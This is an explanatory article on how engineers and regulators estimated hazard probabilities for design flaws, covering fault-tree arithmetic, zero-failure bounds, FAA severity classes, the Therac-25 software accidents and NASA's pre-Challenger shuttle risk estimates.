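# Probability estimates of design-flaw hazards that misled engineers and regulators

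## How engineers put a probability on a hazard

Safety engineers often express a hazard as the probability, per use, hour or flight, that a machine will injure or kill somebody. Manufacturers calculate these probabilities to decide which safeguards a design needs. Aircraft and nuclear regulators consider them before a design enters service, and again when a defect is found later. The methods were developed for parts that wear out and break, and they work much less well for mistakes in design or software. Four machines show this difficulty in different forms: the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the US space shuttle, the Boeing 787 with its lithium-ion battery, and the Boeing 737 MAX.

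### Random failures and design flaws

A random failure is the breakdown of a part through wear, damage or chance, such as a relay sticking or a bearing seizing. A manufacturer with records of many thousands of similar relays can estimate how many will stick in a year, though not which ones. If that number is too high, an engineer can buy a better relay or fit two.

A design flaw is a mistake in a machine's specification, design or software. Every copy of the machine has the flaw from the first day, and it does harm whenever the triggering conditions occur. The accident rate from a flaw is therefore the rate at which those conditions occur, which depends on how and where people use the machine and hardly at all on the quality of its parts.

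The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, gives the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no part broke. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensitive sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown, but those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements, and the software cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. A backup computer running the same program would have cut the engines too.

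Engineers meet this problem most often in software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software designers have very little of the control that lets mechanical engineers choose, to some degree, how reliable a part will be. Programs fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and engineers have no measurement like mechanical stress to show that a failure is near. Littlewood and Strigini think that building the same functions in hardware usually does not solve the problem, because the flaws come from complexity, which remains.

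Some flaws also stay hidden for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Such a fault is unlikely ever to cause an error on a single machine, but across 5,000 machines running continuously it would cause about one a year.

### A fault tree with invented numbers

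Engineers usually calculate the probability of a hazard with a fault tree. An analyst puts the harmful event at the top, works out what could cause it, and then does the same for each cause. The analyst joins causes with AND if they must happen together and with OR if any one is enough. Each branch ends in a basic event, which the analyst breaks down no further and gives a probability. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* gives the example of a resistor that fails open, meaning it stops conducting.

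The probability of a basic event is often a failure rate multiplied by the time during which the failure could occur or go undetected. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives an example with two parts. The first fails 4 times in a million hours, and a failure can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed is about 4 in 1,000. The second fails once in 10 million hours and matters only during a 2.5-hour flight, so its chance of failing is 2.5 in 10 million. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in a billion.

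A simpler tree, with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on that multiplication. If the pressure in a tank at a chemical plant climbs too high, a vent opens and, separately, a cut-off stops the pump. Either is enough to save the tank, so it bursts only if the vent fails AND the cut-off fails. Each fails once in every 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when high pressure requires the safeguard to act.

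| What the analyst assumes | Calculation | Chance that the tank bursts, per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Vent and cut-off fail independently | 0.0001 × 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million |
| When the vent fails, the cut-off has a 1% chance of failing too | 0.0001 × 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
| In addition, a design flaw defeats both on 1 demand in 1,000 | 0.001 + 0.000001 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Independence means that the cut-off is no more or less likely to fail when the vent has failed. This stops being true if, say, one technician sometimes adjusts both with the same faulty gauge. The analyst then has to multiply the vent's failure probability by the conditional probability that the cut-off fails given that the vent has failed. If that conditional probability is 1%, the risk is a hundred times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal the link, because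 each still fails once in 10,000 demands.

The general rule for two events is

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A),

and only under independence does the last term shrink to plain Pr(B). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of the FAA's procedure for defects in aircraft already in service, warns that dependence most often raises the conditional probability, so analysts who neglect it tend to understate the risk.

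The last row of the table assumes that the vent and cut-off both take their pressure reading from one electronic module, whose software repeats an old reading while it restarts. One demand in 1,000 falls during a restart. In the tree, this is another basic event, joined by OR just below the top. Small probabilities joined by OR can be added, so the true risk is 100,000 times the first answer, and making the vent ten times more reliable would now reduce it by less than a tenth of one per cent. An analyst who never thought of the restart would leave that branch out, and the arithmetic would not reveal the omission.

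If the analyst instead suspects the flaw and puts the chance that it exists at one in ten, the average risk is about 1 in 10,000, still far above either calculation without the flaw. But no actual tank has that average risk, because either every tank of the design has the flaw and bursts on 1 demand in 1,000, or none has it.

Engineers have several ways to look for shared causes of failure, but these work only on causes that somebody has thought to look for. Nuclear regulators and NASA use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models whole accident sequences. Analysts lay out the order of events in an event tree, which runs from a first mishap to its possible outcomes, and use fault trees to identify the causes. The National Academies describe a process in which analysts screen the system for groups of parts that one cause could disable, study those groups closely, and only then assign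 a probability to each. The FAA's list of common causes for aircraft includes loss of power, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in requirements or design. The FAA counts any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

### What a clean record can show

When a calculation looks doubtful, it is natural to turn to experience: the machine has run for years and nothing has happened. How much this proves depends on how many times it has run. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which so lucky a run would have only a 5% chance:

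(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For 99% confidence in place of 95%, it becomes 4.6.

A thousand demands without a burst tank therefore support an upper bound no lower than about 3 in 1,000. They don't even rule out the restart flaw, because a tank with that flaw has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. Engineers would need 300 million demands without a burst to support the figure of 1 in 100 million. The bound is only a limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and engineers cannot tell which from the record.

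This method cannot practically show that a system meets aviation's strictest target, fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini estimated that a system that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of failing once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, or about 100 million flight hours. If the fleet flew all those hours without such a failure, the bound would be 3 failures in 100 million hours, thirty times the target, and the aircraft would be due for retirement.

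Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if past trials resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be far more reliable for one user than for another. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in it is another long run without failure. Fixing faults as they appear does improve reliability, but with diminishing returns, because the large faults show up early and the small ones remain. In their data from the testing of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

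The same limit appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at the highest safety level, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Severity classes in aviation

Aircraft designers first rate how bad a failure could be. This rating, called the severity class, determines how rare they must show the failure to be. Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for transport aircraft sets this requirement. The FAA amended the section in August 2024 and issued new guidance to replace the 1988 edition. The guidance describes one acceptable way to comply but does not require manufacturers to use it. It defines five severity classes. The lowest is for failures with no effect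 on safety and carries no probability requirement.

| Severity class | Worst effect | FAA's term | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | Remote | about 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | Extremely remote | about 1 in 10 million or less |
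| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 1 in 1 billion or less |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 in a million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a rate of 1 in 10 million for systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The figure is therefore an allowance based on two rough estimates and a round number. The FAA says that it is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome, however unlikely that failure is.

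A failure's class determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do, as well as which probability limit applies. For a minor failure, a review of the design and its installation is usually enough, with no calculation. For a major one, the manufacturer can often rely on a qualitative argument or on the service history of similar equipment. Hazardous and catastrophic failures require a detailed safety analysis, usually with figures, unless the system is very simple or closely matches a proven one. A hazard rated too low can therefore go without the analysis that might have exposed the mistake. This makes the rating of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that moves the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down, as important as any probability in that case.

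The FAA treats software errors differently from component failures. It defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component from working as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors "may cause failures" but don't count as failures. Manufacturers must consider errors, including the chance that one error disables several systems at once, but the FAA doesn't assign them a rate. Because nobody can test every state of a complex system, it instead accepts development assurance, which consists of planned checks that the requirements are complete and correct and that the finished system meets them. The worse the possible effect, the more rigorous the checks. For software, the recognised standard is DO-178, from the industry body RTCA.

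A calculated probability of 1 in a billion for a computer-controlled system therefore describes the breakdown of its parts and assumes that the design is right. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that if engineers quantify the rest of the risk, it is unreasonable to exempt software, and that no method then available could demonstrate the numbers critical software would need. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the one-in-a-billion requirement had prompted the 1993 paper, and that the approach in the DO-178 edition of the time had not given them confidence. The maker of the Therac-25 did include software in its fault trees, at a single generic failure rate. Whether any such figure can mean much is still disputed.

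System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not use probabilities. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), analysts define the losses and hazards to avoid, model who or what controls each part of the system, look for unsafe control actions (a command that is missing, wrong to give, badly timed or stopped too soon), and work out how each could happen. Leveson and Thomas wrote their handbook for accidents like the Mars lander's, in which every component works as specified.

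## The Therac-25 fault tree and the software it left out

The Therac-25 was a hospital machine that treated tumours with an electron beam, or with X-rays for deeper tumours. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a state-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors. AECL had the computer-controlled version ready for sale in late 1982, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

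AECL analysed the Therac-25's hazards with a fault tree in March 1983, more than two years before the first overdose. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They could not get detailed information on how AECL developed and checked the software, and part of their description of its flaws comes from what AECL told the FDA.

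### The interlocks that software replaced

A turntable inside the machine moved the equipment for each kind of treatment into the beam's path. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In the X-ray position, the beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the dose and absorbed much of it. To get a useful dose through the filter, the machine needed about 100 times the beam current of an electron treatment. A third position held only a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was never supposed to fire there. The basic danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

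Manufacturers traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the turntable is in position. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. This hardware could work without the computer, which was added for convenience. AECL decided not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25. Its computer moved the turntable, read the turntable's position from three small switches, and determined whether the beam could fire. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the program for the even older Therac-6.

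### The assumptions and figures of March 1983

AECL made three assumptions about the computer in its fault tree:

1. Extensive testing, on a simulator and on treatment machines in the field, had reduced programming errors. AECL left any remaining errors out of the analysis.
2. Programs do not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. When a computer makes an error in running a program, the cause is a faulty hardware component or a random disturbance, such as an alpha particle or electromagnetic noise.

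The assumption that programs don't wear out is true, but it is irrelevant to mistakes that are in a program from the first day. The other two assumptions exclude such mistakes. This left only random failures of the computer's hardware in the tree, although safety now depended almost entirely on the software.

The tree did contain boxes for the computer. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. It didn't justify either figure or explain why the second is 400 times the first. Leveson and Turner report the figures without a unit. A rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour would mean one wrong energy selection in about 11 million years of continuous running, while 10⁻¹¹ per treatment would mean one in 100 billion treatments.

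An engineer might have been able to defend a very small probability for a stray particle corrupting the computer's memory in just the wrong way. But the label on the box covered much more than that, so anyone who read the tree without its list of assumptions would have taken 10⁻¹¹ as the probability that the computer would choose the wrong energy for any reason.

It is hard to tell how much these figures influenced anyone. The FDA did not require its full approval procedure for the Therac-25. AECL only had to notify the agency and show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. Leveson and Turner do not report any hospital or regulator using the 1983 probabilities. Leveson (2017), in the retrospective *The Therac-25*, writes that the risk assessment and its later update "led to dangerous complacency". Direct testimony from a hospital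 supports this for the update, but the evidence for the original tree is mostly the confidence of AECL's staff, who told one clinic after another that an overdose was impossible. One operator testified that she had learned in training of "so many safety mechanisms" that she understood an overdose to be virtually impossible.

| Date | Clinic | AECL's first response | Cause as later understood |
|---|---|---|---|
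| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the physicist that the beam could not fire without spreading | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Suspected a faulty microswitch | Unknown, possibly the counter flaw found in 1987 |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Ruled out both the machine and the operator | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Suggested an electrical fault | Fast editing of the prescription |
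| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Reproduced the fault after the clinic's physicist explained how | Fast editing of the prescription |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Found no hardware fault, then a software flaw | A counter that returned to zero |

### The Tyler flaw

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return to move past the other entries and turned on the beam. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second.

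Several routines in the program ran at the same time and shared the same memory, with almost nothing to keep them in step. Programmers call the resulting flaw a race condition, because what happens depends on which routine gets to the memory first. At Tyler it worked like this:

1. The operator enters a mode and an energy. The program stores them together in a shared variable, two bytes long. When the cursor reaches the bottom line of the screen, the program also records that data entry is complete.
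2. The data-entry routine uses one of the two bytes to look up the settings for the beam. It then sets the bending magnets one after another, which takes about eight seconds.
3. During the wait for the first magnet, the program looks for any editing by the operator. When that wait ends, it clears the flag that makes it look. It ignores any changes during the remaining waits.
4. The operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom line before the eight seconds are over. A separate routine reads the other byte, which now holds the new mode, and moves the turntable to the electron position.
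5. The data-entry routine finishes with the magnets, finds the record that data entry is complete and hands over to the next stage. The beam still has its X-ray settings.

The program did not check the turntable's position against the beam settings. The dose monitors could not accurately measure such an intense beam and registered only 6 of the 202 units requested. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54" and paused. The operator was used to such pauses, which had never harmed anyone, and pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who died five months later, had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again.

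Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The malfunction depended on how quickly the data were edited, and Hager needed some practice to become fast enough.

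The Therac-20 had the same flaw, which provides some evidence of how often people triggered it. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began to use it. This could happen three times a week and then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the problem to certain editing sequences that triggered the bug. The Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance on that machine.

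Even if Borger's machine had run day and night, three trips a week would be one every 56 hours. That rate is more than four million times AECL's figure for selecting the wrong mode, if that figure was per hour. The comparison is rough because it uses the worst weeks, when the users were beginners. The quiet months are just as informative, because the machine and the program were the same and only the users had changed. Littlewood and Strigini observed that one program can be far more reliable for one user than for another, and that applies here within a single room. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

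### The Yakima flaw

The flaw behind the January 1987 accident at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital was in a different part of the program. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position, but the beam fired with the mirror still in its path. AECL's measurements suggested that the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads over two attempts, instead of the 86 prescribed for that day. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications related to the overdose.

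While the machine waited for the operator to complete the set-up, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 each time. Another routine checked the position of the turntable only if Class3 was not zero.

Class3 was one byte long, so it could hold no number higher than 255. When the routine added 1 to 255, the result was 0. On every 256th pass, the program skipped the check and recorded no fault, wherever the turntable was. According to AECL's explanation, the operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 rolled over to 0. The program then turned on the full beam, with no target in place and no magnets to spread it. AECL corrected the flaw by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

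*Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, states that the program started its tasks every tenth of a second. At one pass per cycle, Class3 would have returned to zero about every 26 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second.

The 1 in 256 figure is a share of passes, not a rate per hour or a probability per treatment, so it cannot be compared directly with AECL's 4 × 10⁻⁹. Suppose, though, that AECL's figure was per treatment, and that a "set" command given with the turntable in the mirror position had a 1 in 256 chance of meeting the zero. The two numbers would then agree only if operators gave the command from that position in about one treatment in a million, but doing so was an ordinary part of setting up a patient. The real chance must have been much lower than 1 in 256, however, or the clinics would have seen dozens of such overdoses. The window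 for the error was probably shorter than a whole pass, or the accident needed another condition that AECL's explanation left out.

### What 2,700 hours of use could show

AECL left programming errors out of the fault tree on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The company's quality assurance manager told a meeting of Therac-25 users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When the users questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use".

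If all 2,700 hours passed without a dangerous failure, the zero-failure bound is 3 divided by 2,700, or about 1.1 failures per 1,000 hours. If the 1983 figures were per hour, this bound is roughly 280,000 times the figure for the wrong mode and 110 million times the figure for the wrong energy. To support the wrong-mode figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, AECL would have needed 750 million hours without a failure. Eleven machines running without a break would take almost 7,800 years to accumulate that many hours.

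The safety record looks no better when counted per treatment. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, writes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. A run of 30,000 treatments without an overdose gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of an overdose per treatment. That rate is respectable for a program but compatible with several deaths across eleven busy machines.

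These bounds are generous to AECL because they treat hours of use as hours of testing, in which somebody is looking for faults. The quality assurance manager testified that AECL did only a small amount of testing on a simulator and mostly tested the whole system together. AECL also had evidence of remaining errors. Another company witness testified that a problem with the "cursor up" key had appeared in the machine's service mode at two clinics in early 1985 and again that summer, and that AECL thought it had fixed the problem both times. It is unknown whether that problem was connected to the Tyler flaw.

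Longer testing of the same kind might not have found either flaw. Ed Miller, who worked on the case at the FDA, pointed out in 1987 that both accidents required the operator to act within a very narrow window of time. He thought testing was unlikely to reveal every such error, and concluded that designers must prevent catastrophic results when these failures occur.

### Five orders of magnitude

AECL produced its other important number, which concerned a repair, in September 1985. On 26 July, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine had stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was standard practice, and the same thing happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

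AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected that one of the three microswitches on the turntable had briefly failed. Its engineers wired in the errors they thought the malfunction required. They found that an error in one digit of the switches' three-digit binary code could make the turntable's position ambiguous to the computer. AECL changed the design so that the computer could still read the position with any one switch broken, and altered the software to check that the turntable was moving when it should be. It then told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or at least 100,000-fold.

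In its final report to the FDA on the accident, however, AECL wrote that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". The quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the microswitch had been inconclusive.

Leveson and Turner could only guess how AECL calculated the improvement. A microswitch typically has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, and AECL may have used an AND gate to combine that failure with the failure of the other interlocks. One bad switch could mislead the computer in the old design, but in the new one something else would also have to fail. If the failures were independent, the analyst could multiply by another 10⁻⁵ or so. This would lower the estimated probability by five orders of magnitude, which may have been correct for switch failures.

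The claim of a 100,000-fold reduction in risk could be right about overdoses only if faulty switches had accounted for at least 99.999% of that risk. If they had accounted for half, a perfect repair would have cut the risk only by half. The switches may have had no part in the Hamilton accident. Leveson and Turner think a software error is more probable, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those of a later accident at Yakima. Miller noted in January 1987 that the situation just discovered at Yakima had probably occurred at Hamilton too.

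### How hospitals and regulators responded

The hospital in Yakima took the claim seriously. AECL modified the hospital's machine in early September 1985. In December a woman developed a striped reddening on her hip after treatment there. The staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They wrote to AECL at the end of January. AECL's support supervisor replied that neither a machine malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases.

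The hospital's physicist later explained why the staff had accepted this. He quoted the letter's claim of five orders of magnitude, calculated it as a 10,000,000% improvement, and wrote that "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". The staff attributed the injury to an unknown cause and reconsidered it only in February 1987, after the second overdose at the same hospital. They were also misled by their belief that no other patient had been hurt, and they had no means of examining the software themselves. Still, this is an unusually clear case of a safety figure leading people to dismiss an injury.

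The regulators relied less on the claim. After the Hamilton accident, AECL had advised users in the United States to check visually that the equipment was in position before each treatment. The FDA treated the repair as a Class II recall, a category for defects that may cause temporary or reversible harm or have only a remote probability of causing serious harm. It audited AECL's changes, and users then returned to normal operation.

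Gordon Symonds, who headed work on advanced X-ray systems at Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau, found fault with both the hardware and the software and listed four changes that the machine needed to comply with Canadian law. In November 1985 the bureau asked AECL to make them. One was that a dose-rate malfunction should end the treatment, so that the operator could no longer continue by pressing a key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. The bureau also wanted a device that would check the turntable's position independently of the computer. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended the same thing in September, and the clinic's lawyer asked for it in January 1986, citing four further incidents with the turntable. AECL did not install such a device at that time.

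Such a device is directly relevant to the 1987 accident at Yakima, where the turntable was in the wrong position. It would probably not have helped at Tyler, because the turntable there was in the position the operator wanted and the beam settings were wrong.

In September 1986, after the Tyler accidents, AECL similarly told the FDA that its next set of corrections improved safety "by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those at Tyler. The FDA's reviewers complained that AECL had sent no test plan and seemed to have little documentation of what the software was meant to do. The agency was still asking for changes when the second Yakima overdose occurred. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the corrections would have prevented it, but AECL had not yet installed them.

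In February 1987 an FDA official wrote that even if AECL's latest software fix worked, he was not convinced that no other dangerous errors remained. The FDA declared the machine defective and asked AECL to advise clinics to stop using it for routine treatment, and Canada's health authorities did the same. The restriction lasted until August. In July, AECL's final plan of corrections included the independent position sensor and a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software did. The FDA had also made its approval conditional on an independent safety analysis.

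### The reanalysis of 1988

AECL's new analysis, unlike the earlier one, included the software. The company sent the FDA a draft in June 1987, and the final report followed in November 1988. The analysts first examined the effects of each possible failure, component by component. They treated any combination of software faults as a single event, and if software caused a problem, they assumed that no other software would contain it. Leveson and Turner consider this approach reasonable and conservative.

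The analysts then built fault trees, using a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour for software events, which AECL based on the historical performance of the Therac-25's software. If the 1983 figures were also per hour, the new rate was 25,000 times the earlier figure for the wrong mode and 10 million times the one for the wrong energy. The new rate is at least plausible. If eleven machines each ran for an assumed 2,000 hours a year, it would give three or four software events in the twenty months during which the six overdoses occurred.

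Using a single rate for every software error is much harder to defend. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares it to giving every type of car failure the same rate. A misspelt message and a beam at 100 times the proper current have different causes and occur under different conditions. Many of the trees included a computer malfunction, so their results depended on the number AECL had least reason to trust.

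AECL therefore hired an outside consultant to inspect the code for the functions that could do the most harm. The consultant found no way for beam shut-off or dose calibration to go wrong. Leveson and Turner doubt that anyone could establish this for a program designed that way, and the final report doesn't explain how the consultant inspected the code. The consultant also found no faulty path in the code for spreading the electron beam or selecting its energy, but could not be highly confident because the code was complex, it used many variables, and time had been short. AECL decided to add interlocks that did not depend on the computer for both of these functions. Five years earlier, it had put the probability of a failure in energy selection at 10⁻¹¹.

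Fault trees did help make the machine safer. According to the 1988 study, despite the uncertainty about software, the trees showed which single failures and combinations of failures led to an overdose, and which mattered most. Leveson and Turner agree. By June 1987 the new safety analysis had identified four potentially hazardous subsystems, including beam spreading and energy selection, that AECL's corrective plan at the time did not cover.

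None of that required an accurate failure rate for software. A fault tree can show a path from one software error to a lethal dose whether the error is assigned a probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. The 1983 tree might have shown such a path if AECL had included programming errors and left their probability blank. The reanalysis led AECL to recommend ten hardware changes in all, which it expected to have installed by mid-1989.

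## NASA's estimates of shuttle loss before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, the large rockets that help lift the shuttle for the first two minutes of flight. NASA had included this kind of failure in its analysis, unlike AECL, which left software errors out of the Therac-25's fault tree. In 1985, staff at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston estimated the probability of a fracture in a booster's case or joints at 1 in 100,000. Two years earlier, analysts working for the US Air Force had estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 100 from the record of similar rockets.

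NASA's managers had avoided such numbers since the 1960s. Analysts made these estimates only because the shuttle was due to carry plutonium.

### The General Electric study

In IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer during the Apollo moon programme, recalled that NASA had hired General Electric to do a full probabilistic risk assessment of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home. The company put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". According to Cohen, the head of NASA thought the number could do irreparable harm if it became public, and disbanded the effort. After that, NASA "studiously stayed away" from numerical risk assessment.

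The figure looks far too low. NASA attempted seven landings between 1969 and 1972, achieved six, and brought all seven crews home. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of a record that good would be about 1 in 10 million. NASA may have made the spacecraft safer after the study, but Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, attribute the pessimistic Apollo estimates to the method. Analysts who were unsure how often a subsystem would fail deliberately used a high rate instead of their best estimate.

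That kind of caution compounds when many estimates are multiplied together. In an invented example, a mission needs 100 parts to work and each has a 99.9% chance of working, so the mission has about a 90% chance of success. If an analyst cautiously enters 97% for every part, the calculated chance drops to just under 5%, which is useless as an estimate even though none of the 100 entries looks absurd.

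Cohen was speaking about twenty years later, and surviving documents from the time give better odds. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) lists goals for a lunar landing of 90% for mission success and 99.9% for crew safety. When NASA staff combined the reliabilities then allotted to the rocket's stages and the spacecraft, they got 73% for mission success and 96% for crew safety. These figures were targets rather than predictions, so General Electric's analysts could have reached a much worse figure without contradicting them.

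NASA gave up calculating a probability for the Apollo mission as a whole, but its engineers still used numbers for narrower purposes. *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program*, written while the work was still going on, concludes that predictions had benefited the programme, mostly as a consistent tool for designers. Cohen said that NASA still calculated the probability of an individual failure when it had to justify accepting a part that had no backup.

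### Reliability without numbers

NASA also had a practical reason to avoid statistics. According to Levine and McCarty's *Apollo Experience Report* (1972), the agency considered demonstrating the reliability of spacecraft hardware by repeated testing, but this would have required at least 15 to 20 times as many test articles. NASA instead generally tested two production units of each item, one under conditions harsher than it expected in flight and the other for the length of two missions. Such tests can reveal a weak design, but they provide very little information about the failure rate. Even if both units survive, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 78%.

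Will Willoughby, who headed reliability and safety for Apollo, thought confidence should come from good design. He told IEEE Spectrum that testing gives only a snapshot under particular conditions, that reality may differ, and that the results can give engineers a false sense of security. Littlewood and Strigini make much the same point about software. The objection is sound, and it applies to the shuttle's boosters as well.

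NASA relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis for the shuttle. Engineers worked out how each hardware item could fail and rated the worst result. Criticality 1 meant a threat to the crew or the vehicle, Criticality 2 a threat to the mission, and Criticality 3 anything less. An R marked an item with a backup. Items that did not meet certain requirements and could cause serious loss went on a critical items list, which had 2,369 entries before the Challenger accident.

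These ratings resemble aviation's severity classes but have no probability limits. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that an item's criticality alone does not show how much it adds to the risk. A Criticality 1 item that hardly ever fails can be less dangerous than several redundant items that fail often and tend to fail together. A manager with 2,369 critical items and money to improve fifty of them could not tell from the ratings which fifty to choose.

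The Johnson staff wrote in their 1985 analysis, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, that NASA had decided early in the programme not to use reliability numbers in designing the shuttle, because the testing needed to verify them was not practical. NASA relied instead on "engineering judgment" and strict controls on design and quality. The staff added that standard failure rates had proved pessimistic for hardware built to the standards of crewed spaceflight.

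This policy also limited the data engineers collected. NASA did not fit shuttle components with indicators of their running time, although the Johnson staff thought fairly accurate estimates were possible. George Rodney, who took charge of safety at NASA after the accident, said such records were easy to get but expensive to keep. By the late 1980s, when some at NASA wanted to calculate risks, the agency lacked much of the data it needed.

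### Three estimates for Galileo

NASA planned to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter from the shuttle in the early 1980s. The probe's electricity came from the heat of plutonium, which a launch accident could scatter. A presidential directive required the President or the director of the White House science office to examine the safety of any launch of nuclear material before approving it. A panel from NASA, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense had to establish the probability of such an accident. The panel received several studies because NASA repeatedly changed the upper stage that would send Galileo from Earth orbit toward Jupiter.

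J. H. Wiggins Co., a California firm, did the first study between 1979 and 1982. The firm identified the boosters as the greatest risk and noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract chose a lower figure, 1 in 1,000 for each shuttle booster, because the record included motors developed 10 to 20 years earlier. It also asked the firm to consider 1 in 10,000, citing improvements made to the motors for crewed flight.

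The study put the overall risk of losing a shuttle during launch at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Two boosters at 1 in 1,000 each would alone give a risk of about 1 in 500, which is above that range. Older motors may well have been worse than the shuttle's, so some reduction was reasonable. But the committee's first figure implied that the new boosters were 17 to 29 times safer than the record of earlier motors, and its second implied that they were 170 to 290 times safer.

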